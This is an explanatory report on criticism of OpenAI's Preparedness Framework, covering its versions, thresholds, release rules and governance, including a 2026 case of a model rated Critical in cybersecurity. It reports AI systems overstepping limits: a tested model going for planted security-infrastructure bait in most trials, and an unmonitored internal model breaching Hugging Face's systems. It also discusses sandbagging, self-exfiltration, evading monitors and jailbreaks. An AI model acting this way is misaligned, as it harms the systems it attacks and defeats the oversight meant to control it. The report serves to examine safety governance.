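# Criticism of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework by Outsiders and Former Employees

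## The Preparedness Framework and its critics

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests its AI models for dangerous capabilities and decides whether they are safe to develop and release. OpenAI published version 1, a beta, in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. The company wrote the policy for itself and can change it through its own procedures. Other developers have similar policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

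OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers only risks of severe harm, which version 2 (2025) defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI handles lesser harms under other policies. The framework matters to outsiders because OpenAI names particular capabilities, thresholds and decision-makers in it, and they can compare those with what the company then does. Much of the criticism is about how much outsiders can learn from that comparison.

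### How version 2 works

OpenAI tests for three kinds of capability, which it calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It tracks a capability when it judges that the capability meets five conditions. The capability must have a plausible causal path to harm, and testers must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe in the sense above, new (impossible to cause with the tools of around 2021), and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI also studies Research Categories, for which it has not yet set thresholds. These include nuclear and radiological capabilities and sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a safety test than it would in real use.

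Each Tracked Category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches Critical when it creates an unprecedented way to cause severe harm. OpenAI must then also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

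| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training real help in making a known weapon, compared with the tools of 2021 | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or carries out the whole making of a biological threat without a human |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without a human, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a bare goal |
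| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a very good mid-career research engineer at the side of every OpenAI researcher would have in 2024 | Automates AI research fully, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for months on end |

OpenAI wrote that if a model reached the Critical level in any category, it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. Version 2 gives worked examples of safeguards only for the High level.

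OpenAI first tests a new model with what it calls scalable evaluations, which are automated tests that stand in for the real danger. For each test, it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. The testers try to bring out the most the model can do, which is called capability elicitation. They use a variant that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best tools available, because a determined attacker would do much the same. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model. If doubt remains, the company can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an exercise in which human experts attack the problem with the model's help.

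OpenAI's staff put the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. It does not decide on scores alone, but also weighs other evidence, including how sound the tests were.

The staff describe the planned safeguards in a second document, the Safeguards Report. They list the ways the model could cause severe harm, match each with safeguards, give evidence of how well those safeguards work, and assess the residual risk that remains with them in place. They treat malicious users separately from misaligned models, the framework's term for models that cause the harm on their own. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or proposes stronger safeguards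 or narrower terms of release.

OpenAI Leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision and may reject the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the blog post that accompanied version 2, OpenAI also promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model.

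### Astra, the first Critical model

GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, illustrates these steps. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the training data might have included material about older flaws, the testers built a new set from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on this set than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that OpenAI then had to start reporting to the software's maintainers.

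Experts next tested the model against a hardened browser and operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the sealed-off area in which web pages run, and executed commands on the host computer. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

OpenAI reported on safeguards against both sources of harm. In its tests with jailbreaks, or attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for cyber assistance, against 59% for Sol. To see what the models would do unprompted, testers gave them the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and left parts of the surrounding security infrastructure as bait. Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, went for the bait in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is a large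 improvement under test conditions, though a model that recognised the bait would produce the same result.

OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, using the wording of version 2, and gave no figure in that post for the remaining risk. It released the model on 3 September 2026. The news site Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a limited set of organisations would get Astra first and paying ChatGPT customers would get it within days, while a small group of trusted testers would have its strongest cyber capabilities.

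### Timeline

- 18 December 2023: OpenAI publishes version 1, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), with four levels of risk from low to critical.
- 15 April 2025: OpenAI publishes version 2, with the two thresholds described above.
- February 2026: OpenAI releases the first model that it treats as High in cybersecurity.
- 28 May 2026: OpenAI publishes the Frontier Governance Framework, a companion document about its legal duties.
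- 7 August 2026: OpenAI determines that Astra may have Critical cyber capabilities.
- 18 August 2026: OpenAI announces that it will revise the Preparedness Framework.
- 1 September 2026: OpenAI designates Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is easily confused with the Preparedness Framework, but it is a separate document meant to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and penalises breaches of it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework, covering risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion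 risks that OpenAI dropped from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's announcement (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks. Critics who accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework need to specify which one, because the legal consequences differ.

Accounts of the August announcement differ in how strongly they describe the changes to the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already "rewriting" the document after another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company "will evolve" the framework and gives no date for a new version.

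OpenAI does not appear to have published version 3 by early December 2026; web and news searches found none. The newest general account of its safety practice those searches found was *Managing frontier AI risk*, an 18 November overview of its safeguards from training to release. Version 2 is the latest known text. In it, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level first. The company paused some training in the summer of 2026 and described new monitoring and security requirements in its August and September posts, but as far as the public record shows, it had not written a Critical standard into the framework itself.

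### Early reception

The first reviews were more favorable than the later criticism. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long analyses of AI policy, was glad that version 1 existed at all. He wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that it had "exceeded expectations" and contained real, demanding commitments. He liked that OpenAI would test a model each time the effective computing power behind it doubled, while Anthropic had promised a test only at every fourfold increase. He also approved of the separate limits for release and further training, and of the board's explicit right to overrule management, which gave it an option short of firing the CEO.

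In a forum post, another early reader praised the document as clearly written and easier to follow than Anthropic's policy. The reader also welcomed the plan for emergency drills and thought OpenAI was sincere in asking for feedback.

Both reviewers raised objections, several of which have lasted. Mowshowitz called the text vague in places and thought the Critical thresholds too high. He was uneasy that nobody below OpenAI's leadership could veto a release, and compared this with the Challenger space shuttle launch, which engineers could advise against but not stop. The forum post also called for veto powers. Mowshowitz noted that a biologist, Gunn, had dismissed the proposed biological tests as nonsense. Mowshowitz thought this too harsh for a draft but agreed that nobody could run the tests from the instructions given.

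A rule that stops development once a model is Critical still allows OpenAI to build a Critical model, and Mowshowitz argued that such a model is dangerous merely to have. He wanted OpenAI to stop earlier, when further training might plausibly make a model Critical. This issue arose in practice in 2026 with Astra, when OpenAI paused part of the work, tightened its controls and then continued.

Version 2 also had a mixed reception. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety policies of AI companies, judged it clearer than its predecessor about how tests and safeguards fit together, and much better on misaligned models inside the company. He complained that the sections on safeguards generally leave out how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is serious because the force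 of a rule requiring sufficient safeguards depends almost entirely on what counts as sufficient.

### The charges and the evidence behind them

Five charges recur in the criticism from 2023 to 2026:

- OpenAI leaves itself too much discretion, since its own leaders make the final decision under a standard that they also interpret.
- The reviewers are not independent, because OpenAI's leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group and the company chooses when to bring in outside testers.
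- The definitions shift from one version to the next, so that a danger OpenAI once promised to track can later drop off the list.
- OpenAI states no risk tolerance, that is, no probability of severe harm above which it would refuse to release a model.
- The tests are too weak to support the conclusions that OpenAI draws from them.

The people who make these charges fall roughly into four groups, and they do not all have the same things to go on.

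Academics and independent commentators mostly read the framework closely and re-examine the test results that OpenAI publishes. They can establish what OpenAI has committed to do and whether its published results support its claims. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, for example, objects to the removal of persuasion from version 2. It compares OpenAI's reasons with the old Critical threshold, a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest, and finds them unconvincing. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a policy institute in Boston, credited OpenAI with disclosing an unusual amount about Astra, including unflattering facts, but objected that Critical is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI". Such arguments need no inside knowledge, but they cannot show how the Safety Advisory Group behaves when a release date is near.

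Ratings organisations score several companies against the same criteria, which lets readers compare OpenAI with its rivals. They rely on published documents and partly on what the companies tell them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), a collection of replies to the nonprofit's questionnaire, OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes and with three independent testing organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It also said that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model and the candidates for final release. These answers are useful because they are specific enough for the named testers to contradict. But they come from the company under review, and a high score may reflect good disclosure rather than good practice.

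Watchdog groups work from public records, including corporate filings, official letters, earlier promises and the dates of events. This evidence is strongest when OpenAI made a specific commitment and the records show a specific action to compare with it. It reveals less about motive, because a missed step may reflect a deliberate choice, an oversight, or a disagreement about what the commitment covered.

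Among the critics, only former employees can describe from experience how OpenAI made decisions when safety work competed with a launch. But each saw only part of the company for a limited time, some left in open disagreement with its leaders, and outsiders can rarely check their accounts against internal documents. Accounts of the period before April 2025 concern version 1 or the time before any framework existed, so they apply to version 2 only to the extent that the same people and habits remained.

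## Changes in wording between versions

OpenAI weakened some clauses of its policy in April 2025, but not others. It attached a list of twelve changes to version 2, but as Mowshowitz warned, the list is incomplete. It omits that OpenAI ended the search for "unknown unknowns" (dangers that nobody had identified), set new biological thresholds and weakened its promise of outside audits.

In the table below, a change "tightens" the policy if it makes OpenAI's duties start at a lower level of capability or become more demanding. It "loosens" the policy if it makes them start at a higher level or become less demanding. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

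| Clause | Version 1 (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, model autonomy, and a standing search for "unknown unknowns" | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement; five Research Categories without thresholds | Loosens |
| Levels | "Low", "medium", "high", "critical" | "High", "Critical" | Restates |
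| Biology, High | Helps "anyone with basic training in a relevant field", or lets an expert develop "a novel threat vector" | Gives "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Mixed: clearer baseline, one trigger gone |
| Biology, Critical | Includes a model that "enables anyone to be able to create a known CBRN threat" | Keeps the other two triggers and drops this one | Loosens |
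| Cybersecurity, High | "high-value exploits against hardened targets without human intervention" | "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", or automated use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Tightens |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" | The same "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | Tightens |
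| Autonomy or self-improvement, High | "open-ended, novel ML tasks on a production ML codebase" | Equal to giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Unclear: a different measure |
| Autonomy or self-improvement, Critical | Can "survive and replicate in the wild", "self-exfiltrate", or "conduct AI research fully autonomously" | "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new generation in "1/5th the wall-clock time" | Loosens |
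| Release | "a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below" | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" | Mixed: see below |
| Further development | "a post-mitigation score of 'high' or below" | "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards for the Critical level | Mixed: an explicit halt, no fixed level to return to |
| Outside audit | Independent third parties "will" audit the results | Outside testing "if we deem that a deployment warrants" it | Loosens |

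### The thresholds

Mowshowitz wrote that the biological thresholds "have been strengthened" and made more sense than before. They are clearer, and fixing the comparison at the tools of 2021 keeps the bar from rising as new chatbots come into common use. But OpenAI also removed one trigger for High and one for Critical. In version 1, from 2023, a model counted as High if it let an expert develop any new threat. OpenAI explained that even a weak new agent would be an early sign of catastrophic ones. In version 2, help for experts counts only if the new threat is highly dangerous, which makes the model Critical. A model that let a person with no training make a known weapon was Critical in version 1 but is only High in version 2, so OpenAI may continue developing it without the safeguards that Critical requires.

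Stein-Perlman also pointed out that the definition of High does not specify whether the model must help every novice or only one in ten thousand.

The cybersecurity thresholds, by contrast, became easier to reach. In version 1, OpenAI's example of a high-value exploit was an attack that takes over an iPhone without the owner clicking on anything. The newer standard, automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, is less demanding, so the duties begin sooner. The change at the Critical level is larger, because no one could show that a model had broken "all software projects", as the earlier wording required.

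This rewording mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI placed Astra at Critical because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", a phrase that closely follows version 2. Successful attacks on a browser and an operating system would not have met the old test. OpenAI might still have rated Astra Critical under a second criterion, which it did not reword, that a model can plan new kinds of attack when given only a goal. Mowshowitz considered the cybersecurity thresholds "essentially unchanged", which understates the difference. Stein-Perlman worried that the High threshold depends on automation, when a model could give human hackers enormous help long before it automated their work.

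OpenAI split the old autonomy category into three parts. It kept self-improvement as a Tracked Category and moved a model's ability to act over long periods without direction, and its ability to survive and copy itself in the outside world, to the Research Categories. OpenAI said it did not yet understand well enough how these two abilities would lead to severe harm. Mowshowitz disagreed, pointing to RepliBench, a then-new benchmark for self-replication, as a sign that the danger was close. He thought it hopeless to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail". He accepted, however, that the cybersecurity category still covered a model stealing its own weights (the files that contain it).

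Mowshowitz also worked through the second test for Critical self-improvement, a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is a new generation of models every four weeks. At that rate, the company would have built three further generations after about three months, before the test confirmed a problem. Mowshowitz thought at least four was more likely, since each model would help build the next. OpenAI labels this test a lagging indicator, so it is a backstop to the first, but the first requires a superhuman researcher. In version 1, it was enough for a model to independently find a way to double the efficiency of computing power.

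The High threshold for self-improvement is harder to compare across versions because version 1 described a task and version 2 describes an effect on the whole company. Mowshowitz asked why OpenAI measured this effect from 2024 and not from 2021, the year it uses for biology, since a 2021 baseline would already have put the models of April 2025 near the threshold. Stein-Perlman was content with the threshold and did not find models below it frightening.

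Several smaller promises also changed. OpenAI dropped its commitment to test at every doubling of effective computing power, which Mowshowitz had praised in 2023, and a promise about testing fine-tuned models. It replaced yearly safety drills with continuous attempts to break its own safeguards. But version 2 sets out five kinds of argument for showing that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm, whereas version 1 had only one sentence on such models. It also extends the policy to powerful agents that OpenAI uses only inside the company.

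### The release rule

The best-known claim about the rewrite is that OpenAI lifted a ban on releasing riskier models. In the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) wrote that the company had previously refused to release any model above "medium risk" but would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it took appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

Both halves of the comparison are close to the texts, but "risk" means something different in each. In version 1, OpenAI scored each model before and after adding safeguards, and the medium limit applied only to the second score. In version 2, it scores what the model can do without safeguards, then judges the safeguards separately. Version 1 includes an example of a model that scored high for persuasion without safeguards, scored medium with them, and was then released.

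In a hypothetical case, a model can guide someone with basic biology training through making a known pathogen. OpenAI trains it to refuse such requests and adds monitoring.

- **Under version 1**, the model starts at high. OpenAI tightens security and holds back the release. It then repeats its tests on the version that refuses. If that version offers no more than useful help to people who are already experts, it scores medium and OpenAI may release it. If it still coaches the novice, OpenAI may not.
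- **Under version 2**, the model is High and stays High however often it refuses. OpenAI tests the refusals, the monitoring and any limits on who gets access, and sets a standard for each. If the Safety Advisory Group is confident that together they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, it recommends release.

If the safeguards work, the model comes out under both rules. To that extent the apparent loosening is a change of measure.

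The new method also tests safeguards better. OpenAI called repeating the capability tests on a safeguarded model a "flawed approach", and Stein-Perlman explained that a model may refuse a plain question but still answer when jailbroken. Suppose the pathogen model refuses everything in the standard tests, but a known trick gets the full instructions out of it. A careless tester could have scored it medium in 2023. OpenAI promised in version 1 to look for the "worst known case" after adding safeguards, so a careful tester should have tried the trick, but this was not explicit in the rule.

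Version 1 defined "medium" risk in each category, so an outsider could ask whether a safeguarded model met the definition. OpenAI gave that up in version 2, which doesn't define "sufficiently minimize." OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" in its blog post for what the phrase means in practice, and version 2 does contain much more detail about possible safeguards and ways of testing them. But OpenAI itself decides, for each release, what standard each safeguard must meet.

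Mowshowitz called the new rule "a rather large retreat on the commitments" and, a few lines later, "not a functional change". He could say both because OpenAI always meant to release dangerous models once it had made them safe enough, but in version 2 it no longer committed in advance to how safe was enough.

Under version 1, OpenAI could have released Astra only if safeguards lowered its risk two levels from Critical, to that of a model that saves skilled attackers time but cannot build high-value exploits alone. Astra refused about nine in ten requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. Version 1 has no rule for scoring a model that refuses that often but answers the remaining requests at full strength. On a worst-case reading, Astra would still have been Critical, and OpenAI would have had to rely on restricting access to trusted users, which version 1 expressly allowed as a safeguard. Under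 version 2, the refusal rate is one piece of evidence among others.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is the only one of the four original categories that OpenAI removed completely. Version 1 rated models' persuasiveness on a scale that started at the influence of a poorly written article, rose to that of a "country-wide change agent", and ended at the ability to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest. OpenAI described a model with that ability as a powerful weapon "for controlling nation-states".

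In 2025 OpenAI gave several reasons for removing persuasion from the framework. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already forbade political manipulation, and its staff investigated influence operations. It thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and said it was supporting state laws on labelling the origin of AI content. It also wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", citing its definition of severe harm.

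Mowshowitz accepted that ordinary propaganda and scams should be handled outside the framework, but he objected to excluding the most extreme levels of persuasion, for which he thought no society could prepare an adequate response. The only technical ground he could find for the exclusion was the rule that a harm must be immediate or irreversible. He argued that strong persuasion could become irreversible because people whom a model had won over would no longer want to undo what it had done, and that such a model could also convince people that it was not especially persuasive. He feared that OpenAI would put off the problem until it was too late.

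In Goldman and Kahn's article, Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, also objected to the downgrade, calling it a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at several policy institutes, said in the same article that the danger could be existential for children and people living under authoritarian rule.

Others defended the removal. Stein-Perlman thought it was right, though he remained somewhat worried about manipulation and deception. An unnamed safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI could reasonably handle malicious persuasion through its terms of service. The researcher added that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly dangerous than helping with a chemical attack. As evidence that persuasion can also do good, the article cites work at Cornell and MIT in which chatbots got people to question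 conspiracy theories.

The difficulty of testing is the best of these arguments, but it supports a smaller change than the one OpenAI made. OpenAI created the Research Categories for dangers it could not yet measure properly, and it put nuclear weapons there because it could not fully study them without classified information. It could have put persuasion there too, and it did not explain why it didn't. Its argument about the severity of the harm is also hard to reconcile with its earlier remark about controlling nation-states, unless severity is measured only in deaths and economic damage, as in the 2025 definition.

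In version 1, OpenAI placed its tests for deception and social engineering under persuasion, and a sample scorecard included a test of whether a model could convince employees to copy its weights elsewhere. Version 2 puts deception in the Research Category on undermining safeguards and social engineering in the one on long-range autonomy. It no longer covers mass influence on the public.

### The tiers of the Frontier Governance Framework

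OpenAI included manipulation again in May 2026, in the separate document it wrote to meet its legal duties. That document covers four risks, and for three of them OpenAI sorts models into tiers of increasing capability. The upper two tiers correspond closely to the framework's High and Critical levels.

| Risk | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Nearest match in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Wording of High, with "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" added | Wording of Critical | High and Critical |
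| CBRN | Wording of High | Wording of Critical | High and Critical; neither tier covers nuclear or radiological weapons |
| Loss of control | Works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading control | Self-improvement, plus several Research Categories |
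| Harmful manipulation | None | None | None |

OpenAI defines harmful manipulation broadly, to include election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion. But it describes its approach as "exploratory" and sets no capability threshold. Much as in 2025, it prefers monitoring models after release to testing them beforehand. Critics of the removal can therefore point out that OpenAI now treats manipulation as a serious risk in a legal document, but OpenAI has not restored the test it removed.

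The tiers for loss of control are a more substantial addition. They cover a model's ability to deceive its overseers and escape monitoring, for which version 2 has no thresholds. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory too, except where they concern self-improvement.

Because of the copied wording, the legal document's upper tiers for cyber offense and CBRN are almost the same as version 2's High and Critical, even though the legal document covers much smaller harms. One would expect a model to become worrying at a lower level of capability when the harms are smaller. Tier 1 is lower, but it includes models that offer little more than a search engine does.

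The consequences of reaching each level also differ. In version 2, OpenAI attaches duties to each level, including the halt at Critical. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it only reviews the tiers when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and Tier 3 does not require a halt. OpenAI names the latter document as its framework under California's SB 53, so the strictest rule in its safety policy is not in the text that the law most clearly covers. When it published the document, OpenAI acknowledged that some practices in the Preparedness Framework "go beyond current legal requirements".

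### If a rival releases a dangerous model

Version 2 also contains a clause with no counterpart in version 1. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards that it requires of itself in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then act only if it:

- judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
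- publicly acknowledges that it is making the change;
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause drew the angriest reactions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a signal that none of the company's safety promises were "carved in stone" and that competition governed its decisions. Neither man's quoted remarks address the clause's conditions, and the article quotes only OpenAI's one-line summary of the clause. Goldman and Kahn also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. This makes it sound as if the rival's release would permit OpenAI's, but the clause lets OpenAI reduce safeguards,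 and the rest of version 2 does not forbid releasing a Critical model with sufficient safeguards, whatever rivals do.

OpenAI had anticipated the charge, writing that it would stay more protective than the rival "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". In its blog post, it repeated the conditions but omitted the duty to share information supporting the claim that it was more protective.

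Mowshowitz and Stein-Perlman both saw merit in the idea. Mowshowitz thought it gave companies good incentives, because OpenAI would have to publicly announce that a competitor was behaving recklessly. He wanted OpenAI to name the competitor, and a trusted third party to check that OpenAI was taking every precaution the competitor took, and more. Otherwise two companies could each accuse the other of recklessness and both lower their standards. He also warned that the clause would make an easy excuse when the competitor's model was much weaker. Stein-Perlman called the section good but did not trust OpenAI to remain more protective than the competitor. He thought one practical benefit was that OpenAI might have less to lose by admitting that its safeguards were inadequate.

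The conditions answer part of the criticism. If OpenAI follows them, its safeguards cannot become weaker than those of the rival whose release triggered the clause. But they can become almost as weak, and the most careless frontier developer may have hardly any. The first condition is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI alone judges whether it has met that condition.

OpenAI also instructs the Safety Advisory Group to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including dangerous models from other companies, when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient for any release. A rival's release could therefore also reduce the safeguards required in an ordinary decision, and OpenAI attached none of the three conditions to that step. These critics did not raise this point.

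### Wording and practice

OpenAI deleted its 2023 commitment to independent audits. Stein-Perlman wrote that the company had ignored that commitment, and he judged the new wording "weaker but more honest". If he is right, the change removed a standard that outsiders could hold OpenAI to, but made little difference to how it tested its models.

OpenAI's wording can also be stricter than its practice, and comparing the two versions does not reveal the gap. In version 2, OpenAI lists AI monitors that watch other models at work among the possible safeguards against misalignment. It requires such safeguards for large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability, but the clause is ambiguous, which led to a dispute in 2026. That August, OpenAI disclosed that it had not monitored all the training and other internal runs in which models used tools. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is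 rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), nobody was monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated what it could do.

In other cases, OpenAI's practice settles a question that the text leaves open. Version 2 does not specify how certain OpenAI must be that a model has reached Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" such capabilities in Astra, and it began to monitor all of the model's work with tools because of that doubt. This is a cautious reading of version 2, and a later leadership could choose a different one without changing the text.

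In version 1 (2023), OpenAI committed to a dedicated Preparedness team with named duties, including a monthly report to the company's leaders and board. The list of responsibilities in version 2 includes no such team, which left OpenAI free to reorganise the people who do the work. The Next Web reported that OpenAI dissolved the team in July 2026, which would have violated version 1 unless OpenAI had first amended it.

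## How much the text leaves to OpenAI's leadership

Strict thresholds do little if the people they are meant to restrain also decide when a model has crossed them and how to respond. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) made the most sweeping version of this objection in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They went through version 2 clause by clause and concluded that it guarantees no safety practice. That conclusion follows largely from how they define a guarantee, and they were wrong about who sits on the board's safety committee. But they accurately describe the CEO's wide powers under version 2.

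### An analysis of what version 2 permits

The paper applies affordance theory, which began in ecological psychology and deals with what an object enables people to do. In the paper's example, a football makes a game possible, but only for someone who finds it, can play, and lives among others who want to play. The paper treats version 2 as an object of this kind and grades its clauses on a scale developed by the sociologist Jenny Davis, a co-author.

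| Term | Meaning | Example from version 2, as the authors classify it |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Leaves an action open, without pushing either way | Leaders rejecting the Safety Advisory Group's advice |
| Encourage | Favors an action | Releasing models with "medium" capabilities |
| Discourage | Makes an action less likely | Advisers recommending extra safeguards for such models |
| Request | Asks for an action that people can still decline | Board oversight of the leaders' decisions |
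| Demand | Requires an action, with no way around it | None |
| Refuse | Blocks an action, with no way around it | Advisers holding up a decision by the leaders |

They applied the scale to OpenAI Leadership, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee, and reported three findings:

- Version 2 requests evaluation of a small minority of AI risks and demands evaluation of none.
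- It encourages the release of models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm.
- It allows the CEO to release even more dangerous models, especially if other developers do so.

The authors based their finding about scope on the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of more than 1,600 risks from the research literature, sorted into 24 categories. They found that OpenAI requests some evaluation in three categories and some research in three more. In the other 18, which include discrimination, fraud and environmental harm, version 2 merely allows OpenAI to run tests.

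The figure of three out of 24 depends heavily on how the repository draws its categories. One of them, for cyberattacks and weapons, covers both OpenAI's cybersecurity category and its biological and chemical one. AI self-improvement counts twice, once as a dangerous capability and once as a possible cause of "governance failure", because OpenAI warns that faster AI research could outpace its oversight. Many of the remaining categories concern harms that OpenAI handles under other policies. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge this, and list tests that OpenAI ran on its o3 and o4-mini models, including tests for bias, hallucinations and jailbreaks.

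Their narrower complaint is better. OpenAI requires a capability to meet all of its conditions before it becomes a Tracked Category, which can exclude severe harms that are not measurable, not new or not sudden. Even among weapons, OpenAI leaves out lethal autonomous weapons and high-yield explosives.

### Can a document demand anything?

The paper uses "demand" only for a requirement that nobody can work around. A car that won't start until the driver fastens the seat belt would qualify, but a written rule would not, because people can ignore it. This is essentially why the paper finds no demands in version 2, which it calls "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, a criminal statute contains no demands either, and version 2 would still contain none if OpenAI changed every "may" in it to "must".

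Coggins and colleagues examined no other company's policy, which they list as a limitation, so their finding is little evidence of how OpenAI compares with other companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on governance, among other things.

The authors also apply their standard unevenly. They classify the clause that stops the Safety Advisory Group from holding up a decision as a refusal, which their scale treats as impossible to get around, like a demand. But if a document cannot make the CEO run a test, it also cannot stop advisers from obstructing a launch. Their tables also omit the firmest clauses in version 2, such as the rule that High models "must have safeguards" before release and the halt to development at Critical. Those clauses might still rank as requests, but readers should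 be able to see them.

A more useful test would be whether anyone else can enforce a rule against the person it binds. This would distinguish between a statute, a contract and an internal policy. Davis's model can accommodate this test, since it includes conditions such as "cultural and institutional legitimacy", but the paper did not systematically study the legal setting and left it to further research.

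### What a "medium" rating meant

The finding about medium capabilities is based on one line in the list of changes, where OpenAI said it was dropping the "low" and "medium" levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. Coggins and colleagues read this as encouragement to release models with medium capabilities. They point to o1, which OpenAI released after rating it medium for persuasion and for biological and chemical risks, and they treat the practice as showing how much risk OpenAI tolerates.

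But "medium" described how capable a model was, not how likely a disaster was. Releasing a model that is useful only to existing experts is very different from accepting thousands of deaths, and "allow" would be fairer than "encourage". In April 2025, OpenAI held that none of its models could yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards.

The criticism has some merit, though. OpenAI defines High as a capability that "significantly" increases an existing danger, so the framework does not require safeguards for smaller increases, and OpenAI does not say how large those may be. Its test results are also only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, so a model rated just below High may actually be above that threshold.

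The paper's most serious example is less convincing. It links persuasion capabilities that OpenAI had rated medium to news reports of deaths involving chatbots, but doesn't show that those capabilities played any part in the deaths.

### A High model's path to release

The finding about the CEO is on firmer ground. Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that can carry out whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended companies, which is a High capability, and wants to release it in a month. Under version 2, OpenAI's people would have discretion at each of these steps:

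1. OpenAI decides whether version 2 covers the release. It does if the model has "a plausible chance" of reaching a threshold and no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks. An incremental update counts only if its capabilities have risen by an unexpectedly large amount. The Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases.
2. The group reviews the model, but OpenAI Leadership has chosen the reviewers. It appoints the members for one-year terms and may reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. A member who kept objecting to launches could be gone within a year without anyone having to fire them.
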